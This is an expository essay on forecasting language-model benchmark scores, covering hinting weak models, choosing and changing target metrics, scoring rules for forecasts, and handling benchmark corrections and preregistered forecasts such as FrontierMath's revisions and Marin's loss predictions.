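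Logit mixing gives weak models stronger help, but the teacher must split text into the same tokens as they do. It can also help some models more than others at the same hint level. On AIME, small Qwen2.5 models sometimes beat larger ones at intermediate hint levels because their own preferences were weaker. At H = 1, when a model and the teacher preferred different tokens, the teacher's choice prevailed 51% of the time with the smallest model and 37% with the 7-billion-parameter model. Rescaling the teacher's logits to match each model's own reduced the forecast error for the 32-billion-parameter model from 6.4 points to 4.8. The researchers chose this fix after seeing the problem, so it needs testing on new data.

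Random variation between training runs can greatly affect forecast error. On Delphi, the average error was 3.3 points when scores were averaged over three training runs at each compute budget below 10²³ FLOPs, but 10.2 points with the original single run at each budget. Extrapolating a surface over a factor of 1,000 in compute magnifies random variation in the small runs. Two extra runs at 10²⁰ FLOPs use only 0.2% of the target's compute, so a developer should plan for them from the start.

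### Hints for ranking models

Hints can also help rank models whose scores are almost equal, because they widen the gaps between those scores. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave each of their models that scored near zero one attempt per problem, varying the level of truncation across problems. The resulting ranking was about as accurate as one based on five attempts per problem without hints on AIME, or six on Humanity's Last Exam.

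Too much help can blur the order again. On AIME the rankings were best at H = 0.7 and got much worse when the models saw the whole solution, although on Humanity's Last Exam they kept improving up to that point. The researchers therefore use hinted scores only as a starting point, and give more weight to ordinary scores as these accumulate:

weight on ordinary scores = (k − 1) / (k − 1 + 8)

where k is the total number of attempts per problem. With one attempt, the ranking uses only the hinted score. With nine, the two scores count equally. If the hints favor the wrong model, further attempts gradually correct the mistake.

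### Other ways to get off the floor

Hints are one of several ways to obtain a usable signal from weak models while still forecasting the original score.

| Method | What the forecaster varies | Setting that gives the original test | Extra requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints | Help with each problem | No help | Worked solutions or a teacher |
| Repeated sampling | Attempts per problem | One attempt | Many samples and a cheap grader |
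| Fine-tuning on the task | Amount of task data | No task data | Training examples and many fine-tuning runs |
| Grouping by difficulty | Which questions to include | All questions | Every small model's score on each question |

A score of zero often means only that too few answers were sampled. PassUntil, a method from 2024, keeps sampling each problem until the model solves it, which takes 1/p attempts on average if the chance of success is p. This measures the same accuracy more precisely, so the forecaster doesn't have to convert a proxy into the target metric. But the number of attempts needed rises steeply as models get weaker. At the 0.004% success rate that Apple's fitted curve gives for 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a typical problem would take about 28,000 attempts to solve once. Measuring p to within 10% of its value would take about a hundred successes, or 2.8 million attempts.

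A forecaster can instead predict pass@k for a fixed number of attempts. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, did this with the Pythia family, which runs from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. Their direct formula is

−log(pass@k) = E(k) + B(k) / C^α(k)

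in which all three constants depend on k. On GSM8K, the constant E(k), which limits how high the score can go, fell almost to zero by about 100 attempts. The exponent rose from 0.12 with one attempt to 0.375 with 10,000, so compute made a larger proportional difference when models had more attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried a formula based on parameters and tokens, and one based on the probability of the reference solutions, which is a proxy. All three formulas predicted the largest model's performance about equally well. This is better evidence on generated answers than the Apple comparison, and it favors neither the proxy nor direct forecasting. The constants in the reference-solution formula were much steadier than those in the others, and barely changed when it was fitted only to models with far less compute. But its input is the large model's own probability of those solutions,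 which a real forecaster would have to predict first.

The direct formula was reliable only when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. Even then, the error in −log(pass@k) was around 10% with one attempt. For a model with a true score of 2%, an error of that size would give a forecast of 1.4% or 3.0%.

Guessing also raises scores when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. Van Adrichem and colleagues treated the number of attempts as a kind of hint and read the fitted surface at one attempt. The resulting forecasts were generally better than those from an ordinary curve but worse than those from truncation and masking.

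**Fine-tuning on the task.** *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) fine-tunes small models on varying amounts of task data, then fits a law in the amount of data to predict when models will start to score above chance without fine-tuning. The task data helps as a hint would, but it changes the model instead of the prompt. This method suits tasks that have plenty of training examples but no worked solutions. However, settings such as weight decay affect how well a model responds to fine-tuning. If a training recipe makes models easier to fine-tune, the method could predict that they will score above chance sooner than they actually will.

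**Grouping by difficulty.** A benchmark score averages results on questions that models learn to answer at different scales. Suppose models learn half the questions around 10²⁰ FLOPs and the other half around 10²³. Scores would climb to 50%, stay there, and climb again. A forecaster with models of up to 10²² FLOPs would see only the first rise and the flat stretch, and would probably mistake 50% for the ceiling.

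In work presented at ICLR 2026, ByteDance researchers address this by grouping questions whose scores change in similar ways as models grow. They forecast the groups that follow a regular trend, then estimate the full benchmark's score from those forecasts. The predictable questions therefore serve as a proxy for the rest and need the same checks as any other proxy. Some questions would be poor proxies. Krajewski and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on MMLU's sociology questions accounted for 99% of the variation in its overall MMLU score, while accuracy on the professional law questions accounted for none of it.

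### Choosing between the methods

The choice of method depends mostly on the small models' scores. If at least four or five sizes score 5 points or more above chance and the target model has less than about ten times the compute of the largest, it makes sense to start with a direct forecast. If most sizes score near chance and the problems have worked solutions, giving the models hints is more promising than extrapolating from flat scores. For a multiple-choice test and a much larger target model, the two-stage method has the better record so far, though the evidence comes from a single model ladder.

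A developer who has already trained the ladder can usually make more than one kind of forecast, because evaluating small models takes little compute compared with training the large one. If a direct forecast gives 40% and a two-stage forecast gives 55%, averaging them hides the disagreement. A better option is to train one more model, between the ladder and the target model in size, see which method predicted its score, and then refit both.

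## Changing the target metric

A developer who changes the target metric, for example to the probability of the correct answer, has no forecast to compare with the large model's accuracy, unlike one who makes a direct forecast, a two-stage forecast or a forecast from hinted scores.

### The two math benchmarks in DataDecide

Magnusson and colleagues reached a decision accuracy of about 80% or more on both code and math, but with different target metrics. On code, the target was still accuracy, so a developer can predict which corpus will produce the 1B model that solves more programming tasks. On GSM8K and Minerva MATH, they had to use correct probability as the target as well as the proxy. A developer can therefore predict which corpus will produce the 1B model that assigns higher probability to the reference solutions, but not which one will produce the model that solves more problems.

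A metric's value on small models can predict its value on larger ones without predicting anything a developer needs. Models trained on British newspapers will probably assign higher probability to British spellings than models trained on American newspapers, at both 150 million and 1 billion parameters. Ranking corpora by that probability would give excellent decision accuracy. Similarly, a corpus full of textbook-style solutions could raise the probability of the reference solutions at every model size, whether or not the models trained on it get more answers right.

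The two math results even limit how far the new target can agree with the old one. Consider three rankings of the 25 corpora: by the small models' correct probability, by the 1B models' correct probability, and by the 1B models' accuracy. The two probability rankings disagree on at most 20% of pairs. The small models' probability ranking and the accuracy ranking disagree on about 50%, since the forecast was close to chance. For each pair in that 50%, the 1B probability ranking must differ from one of the other two. So

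50% ≤ 20% + share of pairs on which 1B probability and 1B accuracy disagree

and the last term is at least 30%, or about 90 of the 300 pairs. Even with the finished 1B models in hand, ranking them by correct probability would reproduce their order by accuracy on at most about 70% of pairs.

Changing the target metric from accuracy to correct probability might give the developer a better guide to which corpus teaches math if the 1B models' ranking by accuracy is mostly due to chance. But the change would mislead the developer if correct probability mostly reflects familiarity with the style of the solutions. A decision accuracy above 80% is equally likely under both explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

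### The case for a smoother metric

The best-known argument for changing metrics concerns emergent abilities, which small models lack and large models have. Researchers who use the term usually mean that the ability appears suddenly and without warning. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from harsh grading. On their account, the models improve steadily, but a metric that gives no credit for nearly correct answers hides the improvement until late.

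Their alternative for arithmetic is token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. If an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, the distance is about

L × (1 − p)

If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with independent probability p, raising p from 0.50 to 0.70 cuts the expected number of wrong tokens from 5 to 3, and raising it to 0.98 cuts that number to 0.2. Exact-match accuracy at these three values of p is 0.1%, 2.8% and 82%.

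Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the emergence that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, many of them scored in several ways. If the tasks themselves caused the abrupt jumps, the jumps should appear under most reasonable metrics. But at most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of them, and two of these metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities on an existing hand-made list. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models on some of these multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

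Finally, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" created an emergent ability on purpose. It trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. It then counted only the photographs rebuilt with an error below a fixed cutoff, and the count rose sharply at a particular network size.

Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* uses the sum 100 + 278 as an example. An answer of 376 is much closer to the correct 378 than −9.34 is, yet accuracy gives both zero. On this view, the main reason to use a smoother score is that it describes the model better, and easier forecasting is a secondary benefit.

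"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) accepts that large models may still have emergent abilities, and that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, which may have thresholds. In its arithmetic experiment, adding test problems removed the jump in accuracy without changing the metric. A developer who can run more test problems or more attempts may therefore have no reason to replace accuracy with another metric.

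### Objections to the smoother metric

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei replies that people want an exact match for many tasks. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. Giving 37 partial credit because it is closer than −2.591 doesn't help test whether the model can add, and any amount of credit would be arbitrary.

Token edit distance shows how arbitrary partial credit can be. If the correct answer is 378 and edits are counted digit by digit, 376 and 978 are both one edit away, although the first is off by 2 and the second by 600. The value of a near miss also depends on the task. A translation with one wrong word is usually still useful, while a program with one wrong token often doesn't run. I see no reason to expect one partial-credit rule to suit both.

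Wei would consider a smooth metric very significant if it made the important metric predictable, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Bhagia and colleagues have since used loss to forecast accuracy on four benchmarks to within about two points. This is evidence for using a smooth metric as a proxy, but not for dropping accuracy as the target, because readers can judge the forecasts only by comparing them with accuracy.

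The order in which people chose the metrics also matters. Benchmark designers mostly chose accuracy because it matches how people use answers, without considering scaling. Researchers brought in token edit distance and the Brier score to explain jumps they had already seen. Once the scores are known, anyone can straighten a rising curve by rescaling them. Suppose four models of increasing size score 0.1%, 0.4%, 3% and 30%. Relabeling those scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 makes progress linear. Extending the line gives a 5 for the next model, but nobody knows what accuracy a 5 corresponds to.

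A defender can answer that partial credit is an ordinary idea, which a teacher might adopt without having heard of scaling laws, and that exact string match is no more natural. That seems fair, and it weakens the charge of curve-fitting but doesn't remove it. The way to answer the charge is to fix the metric and the formula now, then test whether the formula predicts the scores of models that don't exist yet.

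Changing to a continuous metric may not produce a smooth curve. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored training checkpoints on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, using the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. Both began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level, just as accuracy did. Wei gives the example of transcribing words into phonetic symbols, where even the loss on the answer has a sharp bend. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine that the 2023 paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will jump, so in that sense the abilities are still unpredictable.

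### GPT-4's forecast on HumanEval

OpenAI came close to the test that the curve-fitting charge calls for. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it registered predictions of GPT-4's programming ability before training ended, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula was

−(average of log pass rate over a set of problems) = α × C^(−k)

where a model's pass rate on a problem is the chance that one sampled program passes the tests, C is compute, and α and k are fitted constants.

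Because of the logarithm, a problem can be included in the average only if every model solves it at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest of HumanEval's 164 problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

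The same document reports that GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5. A reader can't use the 67.0% to check OpenAI's forecast, because the forecast was for a different metric. OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the pass rates, excluding the 15 hardest problems, and showed that the forecast was good for that metric. The 67.0% is an ordinary average of pass rates and includes those 15 problems, which are worth up to 9 percentage points.

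Averaging logarithms amounts to taking a geometric mean, and the two kinds of mean can rank models differently. Take two models and two problems.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on the first problem | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Pass rate on the second problem | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Mean pass rate | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Geometric mean | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Average of −log pass rate | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Average number of attempts until success | 5.6 | 2.2 |

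Model A is better on the kind of metric that OpenAI reported, and model B on the kind that OpenAI forecast. Both rankings are correct. A is the better choice for someone who will run one program per problem, but B is better for someone who can keep sampling until the tests pass, because A needs ten attempts on average for its harder problem.

The gap between the two means can be huge. If 25 problems, about the size of one of OpenAI's groups, have a geometric mean of 0.30, their ordinary mean is at least 30% but could be as high as 96%, with 24 problems solved every time and one almost never. Sorting problems by difficulty makes such extremes unlikely. If the log pass rates within a group are roughly normal with standard deviation s, then

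mean ≈ geometric mean × e^(s²/2)

When s is 0.3, the ordinary mean is only 5% higher than the geometric mean, but when s is 1, it is 65% higher. A forecast of the log pass rate is therefore close to a forecast of the pass rate within each of the six groups, where the problems are similar, but not for HumanEval as a whole.

### When the metric decides the conclusion

The number of attempts can change a ranking of real models too. For the seven weak models that van Adrichem and colleagues ranked on Humanity's Last Exam, agreement between pass@k and average accuracy fell from a tau of 0.62 at 5 attempts to 0.05 at 50. On AIME, the order was the same up to 50 attempts.

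A model like B in the table could cause such a reversal. With two attempts per problem, B already solves 70% of them and A solves 59%. As k grows, pass@k increasingly favors a model with some chance on many problems over one with a good chance on a few. Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct ordering of models by capability. Someone who replaces one metric with another on models like these can't defend the choice by saying that the new metric reveals the true order.

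In another case, the choice of score determines whether better models look better at all. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked 28 language models to forecast how simulated civilizations in a strategy game would develop. The models gave five quantiles for each quantity, such as the size of a treasury. The researchers scored these with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

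CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less, and y is the actual outcome. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of yes and y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, so it depends on how far off the forecast is as well as on which side of a single threshold it falls. Lower scores are better for both.

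Suppose two models forecast a town's measles cases, and the yes-or-no question is whether there will be more than 100. The town ends up with 50.

| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 50% chance of 50 cases, 50% chance of 150 | 60% chance of 50 cases, 40% chance of 1,000 |
| Probability of more than 100 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| CRPS | 25 | 152 |

The bold model wins on the yes-or-no question and loses by a factor of six on CRPS, because it thought 1,000 cases quite likely.

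Merrill and colleagues found that stronger models tended to do worse by CRPS at the longest horizon, where the rank correlation between a model's general capability and its accuracy was −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). On yes-or-no questions about the same simulated worlds, the correlation was +0.45 by Brier score. Different questions can't explain the reversal, because it also appeared when the researchers scored the same forecasts both ways. For the four quantities that often fall during a game, they converted the five-quantile forecasts into yes-or-no probabilities, and the correlation was +0.50 by Brier score and −0.50 by CRPS. Stronger models spotted growth, but when that growth ended, their upper quantiles were far above the quantity's final value.

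The reversal occurs only when fast growth may suddenly end. On artificial series with steady growth and the same kind of crash, stronger models did better on CRPS as well. Merrill and colleagues also found the reversal in measles records from 1928 to 1962, though the Brier score stayed flat there instead of improving.

The choice between these two scores has to depend on how the forecast will be used. Both change continuously with the forecast, so smoothness can't settle it. The size of the error matters to a hospital deciding how many beds to prepare, while only the probability at the threshold matters to a bettor on a yes-or-no market. Merrill and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report both scores.

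### Does probability match the way people use a model?

Changing the target from accuracy to probability matters partly because the two do not always move together. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, tested this on 95 open models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, using about 89,000 multiple-choice questions. They asked each model the questions directly. They also turned every option into a full statement and checked whether the model gave the correct statement the highest average probability per token.

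Small models were often better at ranking statements than at answering, while large models were far better at answering. Accuracy on statements rose slowly with size, and instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) barely affected it but greatly improved prompted answers. A developer who adopted the statement score as the target would report modest progress across model sizes where users saw a large improvement.

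This isn't evidence against every measure of likelihood. When Bondielli and colleagues scored the options with the question and the full list of choices in context, the results closely tracked prompted accuracy. The cloze format includes the question but not the list, so correct probability as Magnusson and colleagues measure it lies somewhere between the two. Evidence about one likelihood measure therefore can't be assumed to apply to another.

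*When are likely answers right?* (2026) examines whether a model's answers are more often correct when the model assigns them higher probability. On MATH500, the correlation was almost perfect across ten groups of answers sorted by probability. On other datasets, it varied in strength and direction. The correlation also grew with accuracy. The study concerns a model's own answers rather than reference solutions, but if the same holds for those, probability is least reliable when accuracy is near the floor, which is when a developer is most tempted to switch to it.

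After post-training, a model's loss on held-out text can stop predicting its accuracy on reasoning tasks. *EvoLM* (2025) reports that the correlation between the two was close to zero, while scores from a separate model that grades finished answers predicted accuracy well.

### When a change is defensible

A developer choosing between two training corpora wants the one that will produce the model that is more useful to its users, and accuracy matters only as a measure of that usefulness. Replacing accuracy is an improvement if developers using the new metric pick the better corpus more often, so an argument for the change has to start from what the model is for.

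Changing the target metric is sometimes easy to justify. If a coding product generates ten programs and keeps one that passes the tests, pass@10 rather than the single-attempt score describes what its users get. If a speech recognition system uses a language model to choose between candidate transcripts, it needs the model's probabilities, so the model's accuracy on exam questions is irrelevant.

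The probability a model assigns to a GSM8K reference solution is harder to justify as a target, because hardly anybody uses that number. A student, for example, wants the answer to the problem. The probability could matter only as an indicator of something else, such as how well a larger model trained on the same corpus will solve problems. But then it is a proxy again, with the larger model's accuracy as its target, and it needs the same evidence as any other proxy.

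That evidence has to come from outside the new measure. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, show what this can look like. They wanted to know which base models would write good open-ended answers after post-training. Base models can't yet follow the instructions, so the researchers built 28,683 pairs of answers on medicine, law and finance, complex instructions, and creative writing. One answer in each pair met every item on a list of requirements, and the other broke between one and five of them but had about the same length. A base model's score is

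share of pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher probability

This score is as indirect as correct probability, but Li and colleagues validated it against how well the post-trained versions of the same models wrote answers on the original benchmarks, rather than by checking that small models' scores predict large models' scores on the same pairs. The correlation on complex instructions was 0.91. Accuracy on tests such as MMLU correlated only weakly with later performance on medical questions.

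The correlation comes from models of very different sizes and makers, so it is weaker evidence for a close choice between two corpora. A second test is more convincing because model size can't explain its result. The score ranked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model above a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the smaller model did perform better after reinforcement learning. This is only a single comparison, however.

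Developers who replace accuracy as the target metric should still publish it, even if the change is well validated. Measuring accuracy on a finished model takes little compute, and without it nobody can compare the model with earlier ones or tell how much the change reduced accuracy. According to Viola, the best and worst corpora in DataDecide differ by 7.6 points in mean accuracy across the ten multiple-choice benchmarks, so a developer who chose among them by another measure could lose at most that much.

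Keeping the old score also helps if developers start optimizing for the new one. Wei points out that researchers use benchmarks as optimization targets. If developers competed on the probability of reference solutions, forecasters would need a score for solving problems to tell whether anything else had improved. Publishing both scores is the minimum when the target metric changes.

### An experiment that would settle the math question

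Magnusson and colleagues' question is essentially whether the 1B models' accuracy or their correct probability better indicates math ability that someone could use. The models are public, so a developer could start without any new training by sampling 100 solutions to each of GSM8K's 1,319 problems from each of the 75 models, about 10 million solutions in total. This would remove most of the sampling luck from the accuracy ranking. If the more precise ranking moved closer to the probability ranking, noise would explain much of the disagreement. If the two rankings still disagreed as much, the developer would not know which was the better guide, because differences between training seeds would remain.

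Training larger models would settle which measure is the better predictor. The experiment should focus on pairs of corpora that the 1B models' accuracy and correct probability rank in opposite orders, because only those pairs can distinguish between the two measures. About 90 or more pairs should qualify. The developer would choose ten pairs with no corpus in common, train a model on each of the 20 corpora at a size where GSM8K accuracy is well above its floor, and count how many pairs each measure had ordered correctly. If correct probability had ordered eight or more correctly, the result would be unlikely to be luck.

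At 7 billion parameters and DataDecide's ratio of 100 tokens per parameter, each run would take about 3 × 10²² FLOPs. All 20 would take about 6 × 10²³, or six times the compute of the largest Delphi model. That is a lot for an academic group but small compared with the training runs the result would inform. Models trained on corpora with hardly any math might still score near zero at this size, and the developer would have to replace the affected pairs.

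If correct probability predicted most of the winners, developers would have good reason to rank 1B models by it and treat their GSM8K accuracy as mostly noise. If accuracy predicted most of them, the change would be a mistake, however well correct probability in small models predicts correct probability in large ones. An even split would mean that neither measure is useful at 1 billion parameters for choosing a math corpus. The developer should also test the 20 models on problems from a different source, with solutions in another style, and test them again after post-training, since a corpus could win on GSM8K by teaching models the format of the benchmark's answers.

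## Recording, scoring and revising a forecast when its variable changes

Months after a developer registers a forecast for a large training run, the benchmark's owner may correct some questions, or the team may change the training data partway through the run. The forecast is then for a score that nobody will report. Economists, medical researchers and organizers of forecasting contests have faced the same problem, and developers can adopt their rules.

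### Naming the quantity before scoring it

A forecast can be unclear even when its variable stays the same. Suppose a forecaster gives a large model a 40% chance of scoring 10% on GSM8K, a 30% chance of scoring 20% and a 30% chance of scoring 60%. The best single number to publish depends on the rule used to score the forecast.

| Published forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error, in points | Expected relative error |
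|---|---|---|---|
| 28% (the mean) | 456 | 19.2 | 100% |
| 20% (the median) | 520 | 16.0 | 60% |
| 10% | 780 | 18.0 | 40% |

All three forecasts come from the same beliefs, and each one is the best in one column. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, sets out the general theory. Let S(x, y) be the penalty for forecasting x when the outcome is y. This scoring function is consistent for a quantity T, such as the mean, if a forecaster who believes the distribution F can never expect a lower penalty by reporting something other than T(F):

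E[S(T(F), Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)] for every x, when Y follows F

Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. For the quantile at level τ, one consistent penalty is

S(x, y) = (1[y < x] − τ) × (x − y)

When τ is 0.9, the penalty for a forecast that is too low is nine times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount, so the forecaster's best choice is a number that the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below.

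Whoever asks for a forecast must therefore name the quantity or announce the scoring function in advance, so that the forecaster doesn't have to guess which number to give. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) warns that a scoring function that is not consistent for the requested quantity can badly mislead people about who forecasts well.

Relative error has this problem. The forecast that minimizes expected relative error is also a median, but one taken after dividing each outcome's probability by the outcome itself. In the example, the three weights become 0.04, 0.015 and 0.005, so more than half of the total weight is at 10%, which is therefore the best forecast. Many researchers use relative error to compare methods of forecasting benchmark scores, which gives an advantage to methods that tend to forecast low.

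The median is usually the best quantity to ask for in a two-stage forecast, because it needs no correction for the bend in the accuracy curve.

### How the scale can decide the winner

Epidemiologists have a related problem because case counts vary widely. The CRPS grows with the size of a miss, so it tends to be largest for big cities and epidemic peaks. Some epidemiologists like this because it directs attention to where most people are ill. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse and colleagues (2023) object that it gives little weight to predicting an upswing while numbers are still low. They propose applying an increasing function, such as the logarithm, to both the forecast and the outcome before scoring.

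This can reverse the result. Here are two invented forecasts for a quiet week and a peak week.

| | Quiet week | Peak week | Mean absolute error, in cases | Mean absolute error, in natural logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cases | 20 | 2,000 | | |
| Forecast A | 22 | 2,400 | 201 | 0.14 |
| Forecast B | 60 | 2,100 | 70 | 0.57 |

Forecast B scores much better on the natural scale because it was closer at the peak. On the log scale it scores worse by a factor of four, because it was three times too high in the quiet week. A hospital planning beds for the peak should prefer B, but an office watching for the start of an outbreak should prefer A, since B would have set off a false alarm.

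The mathematics of the CRPS shows where the difference comes from. On a log scale it becomes

∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz / z

so each threshold z has a weight of 1/z. A threshold of 20 cases counts a hundred times as much as one of 2,000.

The same reversal can happen with a benchmark score near the floor. If a model scores 10%, a forecast of 5% is closer in points than a forecast of 16%, but it is off by a factor of 2, while the 16% forecast is off by a factor of 1.6. A developer who cares how many problems the model solves would measure error in points, and one who cares how quickly an ability is growing might prefer logs.

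A change of scale can also change which quantity the forecaster should report. Under absolute error, the median is the best answer on either scale. Under squared error, the best answer is the mean on the original scale but the geometric mean on a log scale, which lowers the forecast in the GSM8K example from 28% to 21%.

Developers often call a forecast right if it lands within a couple of points of the outcome, but this can reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* describes a score with this kind of tolerance that FluSight, a flu forecasting contest in the United States, once used. The score was the logarithm of the total probability a forecaster had put within d categories of the outcome. Suppose d is 1 and a forecaster is sure that the outcome will be either 10 or 12, with equal chances. An honest forecast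 scores log 0.5, but putting all the probability on 11, which the forecaster knows to be impossible, gets a perfect score either way.

### First figures and revised figures

Economists often have several values for the same outcome. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends, revises it in each of the next two months, and revises it again in annual updates. Anyone who scores a GDP forecast has to pick one of these figures. The first release arrives quickly, uses the definitions forecasters had in mind, and is the figure investors react to. Later figures draw on fuller data but may measure something slightly different. In 2013, for example, the Bureau began to count spending on research and development as investment, which also raised GDP for past years.

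The two choices are related by simple arithmetic:

forecast − revised = (forecast − first release) + (first release − revised)

When an economic figure is revised because of better data, the forecast's distance from the revised figure is a fair test of how well the forecaster understood the economy, but if the definition changed, the forecast should be compared only with the first release. Economists can separate the two kinds of revision because they keep archives of old figures.

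People who bet on published figures have learned to ask about revisions in advance. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, a collection of rulings on disputed bets at the prediction market, describes a case where someone proposed an outcome based on reporting that was accurate at the time, without allowing for the source's habit of updating its data soon after publication. According to the guide, anyone proposing an outcome should know the source's practices as well as the question's wording.

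Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts from thousands of people, has more detailed rules. Its administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, for instance because reports conflict. They annul a question when the facts are clear but the question doesn't cover them, or when one of its assumptions has failed, such as the common assumption that a data source will keep the same method. Metaculus doesn't score ambiguous or annulled questions.

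If a source shuts down or becomes inadequate, the administrators try to replace it with an equivalent, unless the question specifies otherwise. They may also clarify a question that is still open. They prefer to do so early, when forecasters can still update without hurting their scores much, or when the clarification adds detail without much changing the meaning. A question can also be written to resolve provisionally, for example on an initial election call, and to resolve again if the final count differs.

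Even a clear rule for handling a change can make the question worse. For example, "If the method changes, use the last value from the old method" could leave forecasters predicting a number from years before the date they care about. A better rule for a benchmark specifies the version and who will run it, and annuls the forecast if nobody can.

A developer that judges its own forecasts, and decides whether the assumptions failed after seeing the result, will tend to annul only the misses. Developers should therefore write the conditions for annulment in advance and publish the number of annulled forecasts alongside the scored ones.

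### The corrections to FrontierMath

The research group Epoch AI changed FrontierMath, its benchmark of hard unpublished mathematics problems, several times in 2026. In January it found faults in two problems in Tier 4, the benchmark's research-level part. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one fault was in the grader, so Epoch could regrade models' existing answers. The other was in the problem statement, and Epoch reran that problem for every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4.

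The cut-off saved work and makes little difference to a comparison of leading models. But weaker models kept their scores from the faulty version, and because Tier 4 had about 50 problems, each problem is worth about two points. A forecaster who fitted a trend through both groups would be mixing scores from two slightly different tests.

A much larger correction followed. In May, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a second version in June, after a human review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 problems corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4, and 123 corrected and 5 removed in the easier tiers. Epoch kept the old version's page online and tested some notable earlier models on the new version. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*,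 a digest of posts about AI, scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar.

A correction like this can make a forecast of a model's score badly wrong even when a forecast of how models rank still holds. Suppose someone forecast that a new model would score 40% on a 50-problem test, and it solves 18 problems, or 36%. The test's owner then removes 7 faulty problems and corrects 12 others that no model could have answered as written. If the new model solves 6 of the corrected problems, its score rises to 24 out of 43, or 56%. The forecast, which was 4 points too high on the original test, is now 16 points too low.

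Epoch corrected wrong answers and removed problems at the same time. Economists would call the first change better measurement and the second partly a new definition. The original version is the fair test of the forecasting method, because the small models' scores used to fit the 40% forecast contained the same faults. Outsiders can't run that test themselves, since most of the problems are private. Keeping old scores online is useful, but the benchmark's owner also has to run the new model on the old version to score an old forecast.

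### Outcomes that change between registration and publication

Changes that researchers make themselves are harder to spot than corrections by a benchmark's owner, which everyone can see. COMPare, a project based at Oxford, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between October 2015 and January 2016. It compared each published report with the trial's protocol or registry entry, then counted the outcomes that researchers had promised but never reported and the new ones they had added without saying so.

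*COMPare* found that only 9 of the 67 trials reported their outcomes as planned. On average, researchers added about five new outcomes per trial without disclosing the additions. The team wrote to the journals about the other 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

Medical researchers may change an outcome for good reasons, such as a better test becoming available. Major journals require them to register a trial before the first patient enrolls, and the CONSORT reporting guidelines require them to disclose and explain any later change to the outcomes. The timing of registration matters because readers can't detect a switch from an entry written after the results come in. *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions*, which extends this kind of check to observational studies, includes only those that researchers had registered within a month of their start date.

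A model developer could switch outcomes by choosing which benchmarks to mention. Suppose a method has a 30% chance of predicting the score on any one benchmark to within two points, and the developer tries it on twelve. If the benchmarks are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least three predictions will be that close. Reporting only those three would make a poor method look excellent. Krajewski and colleagues seem to have averaged only five of their twelve benchmarks in their headline errors, and a registered list would have shown whether they chose those five in advance.

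### Marin's registered losses

Marin had already registered a loss forecast for Delphi, and in 2026 it registered one for a different kind of model, a mixture-of-experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The model had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and trained on a trillion tokens, using about 10²³ FLOPs. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the forecast as 2.252, and the final loss was lower. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the final loss was within 1% of the forecast, so it was between about 2.23 and 2.25.

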